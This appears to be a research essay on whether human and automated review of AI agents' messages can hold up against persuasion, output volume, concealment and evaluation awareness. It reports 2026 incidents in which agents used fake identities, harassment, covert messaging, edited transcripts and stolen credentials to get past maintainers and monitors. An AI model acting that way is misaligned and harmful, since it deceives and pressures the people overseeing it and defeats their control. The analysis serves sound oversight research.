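An agent can hide information in an email for someone other than the reviewer, but it can also write to persuade the reviewer. To get approval to send the auditor the raw invoice rows, for example, it can add a note saying that auditors always need them and that the deadline is tonight. A reviewer who is alert, understands the email and knows its history may still approve it because the agent has persuaded them.

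### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky explored this danger in role-playing games in 2002. He played an AI confined to a box, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. Both let him out, although he had promised to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in the box through at least two hours of typed conversation.

Only the players know how Yudkowsky did it, because they agreed to keep the conversations secret. He wanted secrecy because anyone who read a transcript could say that the argument would never have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents others from judging whether his methods would work on a trained reviewer, or whether a real AI could use them. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is a fair description of two unpublished games in which he played the AI.

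After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for future players. The AI player can promise or threaten anything within the story, but can't offer real money. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can refuse for any reason or none. The rules also exclude several protections that a real relay could use. The gatekeeper decides alone, without a committee or real advice from friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. If the gatekeeper wants to test an invention, the AI player decides the result.

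Time to think might have changed at least one result. In 2013 a forum user called Tuxedage lost a game as the AI, then won one against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, and had lost two more by the end of September. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage advises AI players not to give the gatekeeper time to think. When another user asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the decision to let the AI out, SoundLogic said no, after a fair bit of thought, and described going through something like a phase that lasted quite a while. A reviewer who could wait until the next morning might have come out of that phase before approving anything.

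Other gatekeepers have lost too. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one such game. But Tuxedage described AI wins as rare among many games, and thought a gatekeeper should win by default. Players chose whether to report their games, so we can't reliably estimate a win rate from the reports.

The gatekeeper's job in the game is also easier than a reviewer's. A gatekeeper can win by refusing everything, and Tuxedage recommends committing to that beforehand, but a reviewer has to approve most messages.

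### AI against champion debaters

Experiments with real AI models give much better evidence about persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four of them, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

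The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
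| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned as the coached group. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then moved opinions about one point more than before, a gain that could be due to chance.

A change of a few points on a scale is different from a decision to approve a message, but two other results are closer to such a decision. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers who had raised money for such causes increased it by about 7 pence. Little money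 was at stake, but participants did act on what the AI told them.

### Limiting how much the agent may say

The AI had an obvious advantage in the length and speed of its replies. It wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed in some conversations, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

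This is a good argument for limiting how much an agent may say to its reviewer. A limit is easy to enforce, and shorter text also leaves less room for hidden information. But the restricted AI still moved opinions by almost ten points, about 70% of what it achieved without the limits. Even though it was no more persuasive than a well-prepared champion debater, few companies would want their reviewers to face that much persuasion all day.

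The experiment changed length and speed together, so its results don't show the effect of each separately. Limiting length is probably more useful in a relay, because a reviewer can leave an approval prompt open for as long as they like, however quickly the agent wrote it.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the AI won by supplying more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI, and groups of persuaders who made more claims generally moved opinions further. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters did as well as the restricted AI with only four or five claims per conversation, judging by the published figures. A relay that limited how many facts an agent could present might therefore reduce the agent's influence less than expected.

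*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger project, reached a similar conclusion about information. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Giving the model information about the listener helped by less than one point with every method tested. That suggests an agent wouldn't need a reviewer's personal details to be persuasive. But the information was mostly about people's demographics and political attitudes, whereas an agent in a relay could learn from hundreds of decisions by the same reviewer.

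The 2025 project also compared conversations with a single 200-word message from the same model. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so a single message kept about two thirds of the effect. Forbidding the agent to reply to a reviewer's objections might therefore reduce its influence about as much as the limits on length and speed did. Both restrictions reduce the amount of information the agent can give, so a relay that used both probably wouldn't get the full benefit of each.

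A delay may help less than SoundLogic's second thoughts suggest. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 project kept 36–42% of their original change in opinion. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but no reviewer can wait that long. If the effect fades this slowly, most of it may remain the next morning. A stronger reason for a delay is to give the reviewer time to check the agent's claims.

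That check matters because people are poor at noticing false claims as they read. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Checking 37 claims at a minute each would take more than twice as long as the typical conversation.

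In the 2025 project, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model trying to present as many facts as possible may run out of reliable ones. The loss of accuracy doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones, but an agent whose developer rewarded it for being convincing could still mislead a reviewer without trying to.

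Developers could reward persuasion without meaning to. In one version of the 2025 tests, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This raised a small open model's effect from about six points to nine, which matched or exceeded the effect of a much larger version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The second model had learned from records of which replies had changed people's minds. A relay produces a similar record each time a reviewer approves or refuses a message, so training agents on reviewers' decisions could make them more persuasive as well as better at hiding messages.

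### Persuading people of wrong answers

Political questions usually have no correct answer, so those experiments can't show how often an AI talks people into a mistake. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a quiz. Each participant answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some participants worked alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

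| | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so Claude's deceptive arguments raised the error rate from about 30% to 45%, roughly twice the increase that human persuaders caused. Most answers were still correct, but the questions covered general knowledge, and participants could form their own view of them. A reviewer often has less information for judging an agent's explanation of why a server needs a new setting.

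Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. At first, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than the humans' advice. The gap narrowed by about one point with each further question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. The human persuaders' success rate stayed the same throughout.

As the quiz continued, participants followed Claude's arguments for wrong answers less often, but followed its arguments for right answers about as often. When a participant had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Liu and colleagues conclude that participants learned to discount Claude after seeing that it was unreliable. A similar experience with a human persuader made no noticeable difference to how often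 participants followed that person's later advice.

A reviewer in a relay can't count on the same protection. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, often on questions where people could tell it was wrong. An agent with its own aims could give honest explanations for months and mislead the reviewer only once, when it mattered. Each honest explanation would give the reviewer another reason to trust the next. The reviewer would probably become more sceptical, as the quiz takers did, if the agent often made bad requests and argued for them badly.

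Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's confident language helped, since it used more words like "completely" and "totally" than the humans did. But the AI models in the 2026 political experiments used fewer such words than their human rivals and were still more persuasive. A reviewer who watched for overconfidence could easily miss a persuasive agent that wrote in a measured tone.

### From survey participants to reviewers

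None of these participants had a duty to refuse anything. The people in the political experiments had no reason to resist a good argument, and nobody warned them that their partner might be dishonest. The quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a human or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". A reviewer does have that duty, and usually a rule to apply. If the rule says that auditors get only summary totals, the reviewer can refuse to send the raw rows without having to win an argument about whether an auditor might need them.

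A clear rule could remove much of the agent's influence, since the reviewer wouldn't have to weigh its reasons. But many approvals call for judgement, such as whether a change to a database is safe enough, and the reviewer may not know whether the agent's technical argument is sound. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and still 5.4 among those who knew more.

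Shifts in opinion also don't translate directly into approvals. A shift of ten points out of 100 may not change the decision of a reviewer who is certain that a command is dangerous, but a much smaller shift could be enough if they are almost ready to approve it. An agent that could choose its requests would do best with those the reviewer was already close to approving, and the AI persuaders in the experiments had no such choice.

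A warning would probably help, though it is hard to say how much. In Li and colleagues' study, people missed most attacks even with a well-timed alert, and they were not facing an agent that argued back. The experiments with persuasive AI gave people no comparable alert. A relay would need to be tested with both a warning and a persuasive agent, using trained reviewers who know that the agent may be trying to mislead them and who have to approve or refuse its actual requests.

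Reviewers at work also face pressures that survey participants don't. A participant in a 14-minute chat has nothing else to do, but a reviewer may have 50 other messages waiting and a colleague asking why the agent has stopped. That reviewer may click "approve" without believing the agent's explanation, as long as it gives them an acceptable reason to.

### Two maintainers who refused

Two incidents from 2026 show what agents did when real maintainers of open-source software stood in their way. Maintainers are volunteers who decide which changes go into the software. They are in much the same position as a reviewer in a relay, since outside code enters the project only if they approve it.

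The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models in July 2026, which tested how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. After someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

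The agent could create accounts and contact people directly, so the maintainer saw what looked like several independent supporters. In a strict relay, the agent would have needed approval for each account and message, and a reviewer who saw them all come from the same agent would have had good reason to be suspicious.

The case also shows a limit to outside advice, one of the protections that Yudkowsky's rules excluded. An unsure reviewer may ask other people what they think, but their answers help little if the agent can supply those people. Advice is safer from colleagues the reviewer already knows and can contact without going through the agent.

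The refusal is encouraging, but it is a single decision. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the model developers' safeguards against hacking were off. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the agent believe there was no permitted way to solve the task. AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often agents behave like this at work. They matter less for judging how a maintainer responds, since the maintainer had a real project to protect.

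The other agent, MJ Rathbun, attacked the maintainer's reputation. In February 2026, it proposed a speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he closed the request as a matter of routine. The project required a human who could show that they understood any new code, and he had set this task aside so that new programmers could learn from it.

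The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words in which it accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts. It later apologised. The project never accepted the code, and the maintainers later decided the improvement wasn't worth having.

Most of the agent's post was about Shambaugh's motives, and it made refusing unpleasant. Persuasion experiments don't measure this kind of pressure. A reviewer could still believe a message was harmful and approve it to avoid a public quarrel. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post instead of to his account or the full discussion.

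Shambaugh was unusually hard to intimidate. He explains that he already knew the author was an AI agent, had removed his personal information from commercial databases, and had time to publish a reply the same day. He believes a similar attack would work today against the right person.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. The operator had set up the agent to run with little supervision. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

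The agent was thus bringing some of its decisions to a human who didn't want to make them. A relay would have held the post until the operator approved it, which might have stopped the attack. But an operator who dismisses an agent in five words may not read a long post carefully either.

A company can protect its reviewers from some of this by hiding their names from the agent and preventing it from publishing anything without review. Ordinary pressure from colleagues would be harder to remove. If a manager treats every refusal as a delay, the reviewer has a reason to give in before the agent writes anything. Successful pressure may also be harder to discover than these two failures were, because a maintainer who accepts bad code may never learn that the people who recommended it didn't exist.

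### Withholding the agent's explanations

One way to protect reviewers from persuasion is to show them the proposed action and the relevant facts, but not the agent's arguments for the action. The drawback is that reviewers lose whatever help those arguments would have given them in deciding.

An AI's explanations didn't help people in an experiment by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the facts of the case and an AI's prediction. Some also saw the AI's explanation, in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

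Explanations did not significantly change how often people were right. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Without explanations, people were better at telling its good predictions from its bad ones. The extremely persuasive style worked less well than the neutral one, perhaps because it was so exaggerated, and it slowed people down.

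For a relay, following a wrong prediction is like approving a harmful message, so the neutral explanations are the more worrying result. Ordinary, reasonable-sounding explanations were enough to make people rely on the AI more. They were also honest in that they supported the prediction the AI had actually made. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier research in which deceptive explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones.

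A reviewer who sees no explanations could lose useful help. In the quiz, Claude's advice raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. On those figures, the advice would do more good than harm if more than about 55% of it was honest (15.1 divided by the sum of the two effects). Most agents would easily meet that standard. But the average matters less when a single bad explanation could persuade a reviewer to approve sending a customer database to a thief.

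A reviewer can see the facts about an action without seeing the agent's arguments for it. The system can itself record which file an email contains and where the file came from, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor did, and show this to the reviewer without asking the agent to justify sending the email. A display built from the agent's own account, like the one Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, can repeat the agent's mistakes.

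Some messages are themselves arguments, so a relay can't remove the argument without removing the message. If a company asks an agent whether to replace a supplier, it wants a recommendation and the reasons for it. The reviewer could still ask for a short answer with links to the evidence, and check that evidence before accepting the conclusion. An agent can also write persuasive comments inside a program or give a file a reassuring name, so a limit on the explanation box alone would leave it other ways to persuade the reviewer.

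An explanation can also expose a mistake. If the agent writes that it is attaching summary totals but the file contains raw invoice rows, the reviewer can see that something has gone wrong. A reasonable compromise would be for the reviewer to decide first from the recorded facts and only then read the agent's explanation. They could use it to change an approval to a refusal, but would need new, independently checked evidence to change a refusal to an approval. The explanation could then still reveal the agent's errors, but a good argument alone would no longer be enough to get a message through. None of these experiments tested such a rule, and it would slow every decision where the reviewer had to read both the facts and the explanation.

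## How capable an agent must be before message-by-message review fails

Persuading a reviewer takes a different ability from sending them more requests than they can read, and an agent may have one without the other. So each way that message-by-message review can fail has its own capability threshold, which depends on the reviewer as well as the agent. A database change that a finance manager can't judge may be routine for a database engineer.

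| Ability | Point at which review fails | Have 2026 systems reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Output volume | Messages arrive faster than people can judge them, at roughly 110 an hour per reviewer | Yes, easily |
| Expertise | The reviewer can't tell a harmful message from a sound one in the time available | Yes for most non-specialists; for specialists, only in some fields |
| Planning across steps | The harm depends on more earlier steps than the reviewer can remember and connect | Yes, where the reviewer has no good record of those steps |
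| Concealment | The harmful part of a message looks ordinary to the reviewer | Partly: models can hide short messages in tests, usually with help |
| Persuasion | The agent's arguments win approval that the facts don't justify | Probably for untrained people; nobody has tested trained reviewers with a clear rule |

The last column is a rough judgement because most of the evidence comes from tests rather than working relays. An agent needs to cross only one of these thresholds to get something harmful approved.

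### More messages than anyone can read

An agent needs less intelligence to overwhelm a reviewer with volume than to defeat review in other ways. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took about 33 seconds when the prompt stated the combined consequence of the agent's steps. At that pace, one person would need about 92 hours, or more than two working weeks, to review 10,000 actions. If a filter sent the person only 720 of them, the review would still take about 6.6 hours, most of a working day. Both figures are probably too low, because some decisions take much longer than the median and nobody can keep up that pace without breaks.

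The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, illustrates how much a large group of agents can produce. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and intended each to work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

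Reading 70,000 messages at 33 seconds each takes about 640 hours, so five or six people would have had to read around the clock. They would have fallen behind almost at once, because the agents sent over 1,000 messages in the first few hours, which would take nine hours to read. A strict relay would also have had to review the commands each agent ran, adding greatly to the total.

The agents posted their messages by creating folders in a shared store of software packages, using only the permissions they needed to install software. A typical message was a long folder name in capital letters and underscores. A reviewer might have stopped much of what followed by asking what the first folder was for, but probably wouldn't have asked after approving a few hundred of them.

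Hiring more reviewers would solve only part of the problem, because each would see only some of the agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. A reviewer responsible for one of those nine might have seen a small, odd task without learning what plan it served.

People can't keep up even when they review transcripts afterwards. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its own models had broken into real systems during tests. It used an automated first pass to pick out 9.2 million for its model Claude to review. Even at 33 seconds each, which is too short to read a whole transcript, a person would need more than 40 years of full-time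 work to review those 9.2 million.

### Ten attempts against a good reviewer

Suppose a reviewer catches a share d of harmful messages and an agent sends k of them. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the probability of stopping all of them is d^k. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands. At that rate, the probability of stopping all ten of ten harmful messages is 0.89^10, or about 31%, so the agent has about a 69% chance of getting at least one through. To have a 99% chance of stopping all ten, the reviewer needs a catch rate of 0.99^(1/10), or about 99.9%.

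| Catch rate | Chance that at least one of 10 gets through | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 99.97% | almost 100% |
| 89% | 69% | 99.999% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

A reviewer's errors aren't always independent, and that can help the reviewer. If a reviewer always recognises 89% of the kinds of harmful message and never recognises the other 11%, an agent that sends the same kind ten times has only an 11% chance of success, the same as if it had sent one message.

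An agent that learns from refusals does better than the formula predicts, because each attempt is harder to catch than the last. Suppose the catch rate starts at 89% and falls by five percentage points after each refusal, reaching 44% on the tenth attempt. The chance of stopping all ten is then about 1%, compared with 31% if the rate stayed at 89%. The five-point drop is made up, but even modest learning would make a reviewer who starts with a high catch rate unlikely to stop every attempt.

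When someone publicly questioned the malicious code that Mythos 5 had submitted to a software project, the agent considered continuing under a fresh identity, according to AISI. Agents can also learn from one another's failures. METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest of the group. If agents share information like this, ten agents with one attempt each may do as well as one agent with ten attempts.

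The best defence is to stop the agent the first time it submits something harmful. However many attempts it had planned, it then gets only one, with an 11% chance of success. But the reviewer has to know that the message was an attack and not a mistake or a false alarm. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had a false alarm rate of 8%. At that rate, a company that shut an agent down after every refusal would do so about 80 times per 1,000 harmless messages. The replacement may also be able to use what an earlier agent left behind. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

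### Longer projects and unfamiliar work

On a longer project, a reviewer has more messages to connect. An agent's time horizon is the usual measure of how long a project it can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert, so an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the expert.

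METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. If an agent works five times as fast as an expert, a reviewer who wanted to understand everything it did would have to follow a week of expert work every day.

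People disagree about how far these numbers apply to real work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear success criteria. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's method are 33 times what OpenAI has measured on its own internal work and 41 times what Google has measured on its own.

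This dispute matters less for a relay than it might seem, because an agent doesn't need a week-long plan to do something that a reviewer fails to piece together. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved about a quarter of harmful proposals after at most 12 steps of work, even when the prompt stated the combined consequence.

An agent may need a longer plan to get around an obstacle, though. In one of the incidents Anthropic found, Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise and had been told, wrongly, that it had no internet access. It wanted to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where most Python packages are published. That required an email address, and the email address required a phone number. The model tried to pay for a number with other people's payment credentials and with cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't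 blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Some of these steps, such as opening an email account, would look harmless in an approval prompt. But a reviewer who knew that the exercise was supposed to be offline could have refused the first connection to the internet without understanding the later steps. Long plans are most dangerous when the early steps break no simple rule, as in ordinary office work, where an agent has good reasons to open files and write to people.

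AI models' expertise is also uneven. When METR asked models to design tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

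These results are reassuring for an expert who reviews work in their own field. They are much less reassuring for a non-specialist, because review can fail once the agent's work is too hard for that particular reviewer to follow. Poor judgement in an agent only partly helps the reviewer, because it also leads to more unintentional mistakes that the reviewer has to find.

### Agents that hide their actions or know someone is watching

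An agent can hide what it does without using any secret code. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. They had worked out how to run a different command from the one shown in the record, and did so because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read the transcripts. All the alterations METR saw were small. A relay would be exposed to the same trick if it ran and recorded commands inside the agent's own environment.

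Models may also reveal less in their written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Recent models can solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier ones without writing down any working, according to a Chinese news article on the research (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). They are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Both abilities could help an agent plan something without leaving a written record.

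Another problem is that a model may be able to tell when someone is testing it and change its behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls this evaluation awareness and warns that it increasingly affects tests for deception. Anthropic looks for it in models' internal states, and estimates that it shaped a real choice in 43% of the test transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three slightly earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

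A clean test record can be much weaker evidence of safety if the agent recognises tests. Suppose one agent in ten has harmful aims, and such an agent acts on them 10% of the time when it believes nobody is testing it. If it can't recognise tests, it has only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 of them without a violation (0.9^50), so a clean record lowers the probability that an agent is harmful from 10% to about 0.06%. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, its chance of a clean record is about 61% (0.99^50), so the same record lowers the probability of harmful aims only to about 6%, roughly a hundred times higher than in the first case.

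In a strict relay, the agent can assume that someone will read every message. As long as that remains true, an agent that behaves well only when watched still behaves well. The danger comes when a company sees a year of good behaviour and decides to review less, or when the reviewer stops reading for the same reason, because that year is little evidence of what the agent would do with less review.

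Testers can try to make their tests harder to recognise. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes tests that none of the models tried could reliably tell from real use, but several more capable models have come out since then (April 2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI recreated the attack on the software project, but the two organisations disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the difference.

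Believing that a situation is a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the people it targeted were simulated. But in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

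### Being able to defeat review and trying to

The chance of harm from a project is roughly the chance that the agent tries to get a harmful message past the reviewer, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The first depends on the agent's disposition and the second on its ability.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in AISI's July tests, or about 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If an agent tried to get something harmful approved in 21% of its projects, and made ten attempts in each of them against a reviewer who caught 89% of attempts, it would succeed in about 14% of all its projects. If training reduced that 21% to 1%, it would succeed in about 0.7%, which is much lower but still about 70 harmful projects in 10,000.

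More capable models aren't always more inclined to cause harm. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. AISI tested whether models would continue sabotaging research once sabotage was under way. Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. None of the models began sabotage unprompted. Smaller misconduct is much more common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability tests.

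Anthropic also describes an internal model about as capable as Mythos 5 that broke into other companies' systems during an exercise, then stopped after identifying the systems as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same exercise, it usually carried on with the attack, so it may have stopped partly by luck rather than because its disposition was better than Mythos 5's.

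As that case suggests, disposition is harder to measure than ability because it varies so much with circumstances. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In OpenAI's test, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had mostly received impossible tasks. A relay could accidentally create a similar situation if a reviewer refused every honest way to finish a job and left the agent to keep trying.

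An agent's ability may also affect how often it attempts harm. If it can predict what a reviewer will catch, it may wait until it expects to succeed, so an agent that rarely tries could try more often after an upgrade, even if its aims stayed the same. In research by Taylor and colleagues, Mythos 5.2 usually refused when asked to break out of a sandbox, but when it did try, it got past the monitor far more often than earlier models had. A company would reach opposite conclusions about whether the agent had become safer depending on whether it looked only at the refusals or only at the successful escapes.

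A company therefore can't choose its level of review based only on the agent's disposition. If even one successful attempt at harm would be disastrous, it makes more sense to assume that the agent will try at some point and ask whether the reviewer would stop it.

### When approving every message can still work

Even a weak agent can get harmful commands past a tired reviewer. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, though nobody had disguised those commands or argued for them. A ten-line script could have submitted them. Using a less capable agent therefore doesn't make careless review safe, although such an agent would probably do less damage with each approval.

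Careful review can protect against even a very capable agent if the messages are few, arrive slowly and are easy to understand, and if an expert judges them with the help of independent checks. Suppose an agent prepares ten supplier payments a week. An accountant who knows the suppliers spends fifteen minutes on each, software recalculates the amounts, and a colleague telephones any supplier whose bank details have changed. Each payment has one correct amount and one correct account, so greater capability gives the agent little extra opportunity to cheat. The whole job takes the accountant two and a half hours a week, so there is no reason to hurry.

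When checks are independent, their miss rates multiply. Three checks that each catch 89% of harmful messages would together miss only about 0.13%, and the chance that at least one of ten harmful messages got past all three would be about 1.3%. But the miss rates multiply only if the checks fail for different reasons, and Anthropic's testers and its automated reviewer tended to miss the same dangerous commands. A telephone call and a recalculated total are more likely to be independent than two people reading the same prompt.

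Several checks worked in the AISI incident. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public became suspicious and opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage. AISI's security team noticed data leaving its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then the agents had been taking unsanctioned actions for up to three days, because nobody had been watching the tests as they ran.

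Most work companies give agents is very different from those ten payments. A coding agent may need to run 200 commands in a day, and an expert who spent fifteen minutes reviewing each one would need 50 hours.

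## Automated reviewers in place of a person

Few companies could pay for 50 hours of expert review for each day an agent works, so developers of coding agents have begun to give the job to a second AI model. Anthropic announced such a reviewer in March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and auto mode has since become Claude Code's default. OpenAI released Auto-review, its equivalent for Codex, in April. In *权限*, a Chinese version of its permissions guide, OpenAI still tells users to start with human approval for most tasks.

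In Anthropic's tester experiment, auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6%. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and much of the harm a reviewer has to stop is harder to recognise.

### How auto mode decides

At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then proposed publishing it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

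Anthropic's documentation gives the order in which the system checks an action like this. The first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules. A rule can forbid a command, allow it or demand a human prompt. Auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. Harmless types of action. Reading files and editing files in the project folder mostly go ahead without review.
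3. The classifier, a separate AI model that judges everything else, with a few exceptions that go straight to the user.

An attempt to publish the report would reach the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the material because it can contain prompt injections. A separate filter scans this material and warns the agent if something looks like planted instructions.

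Limiting what the classifier is shown can remove information it needs. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked that name up or invented it. When Anthropic tried showing the classifier everything, it did worse at recognising overeager actions. A version given only the commands missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

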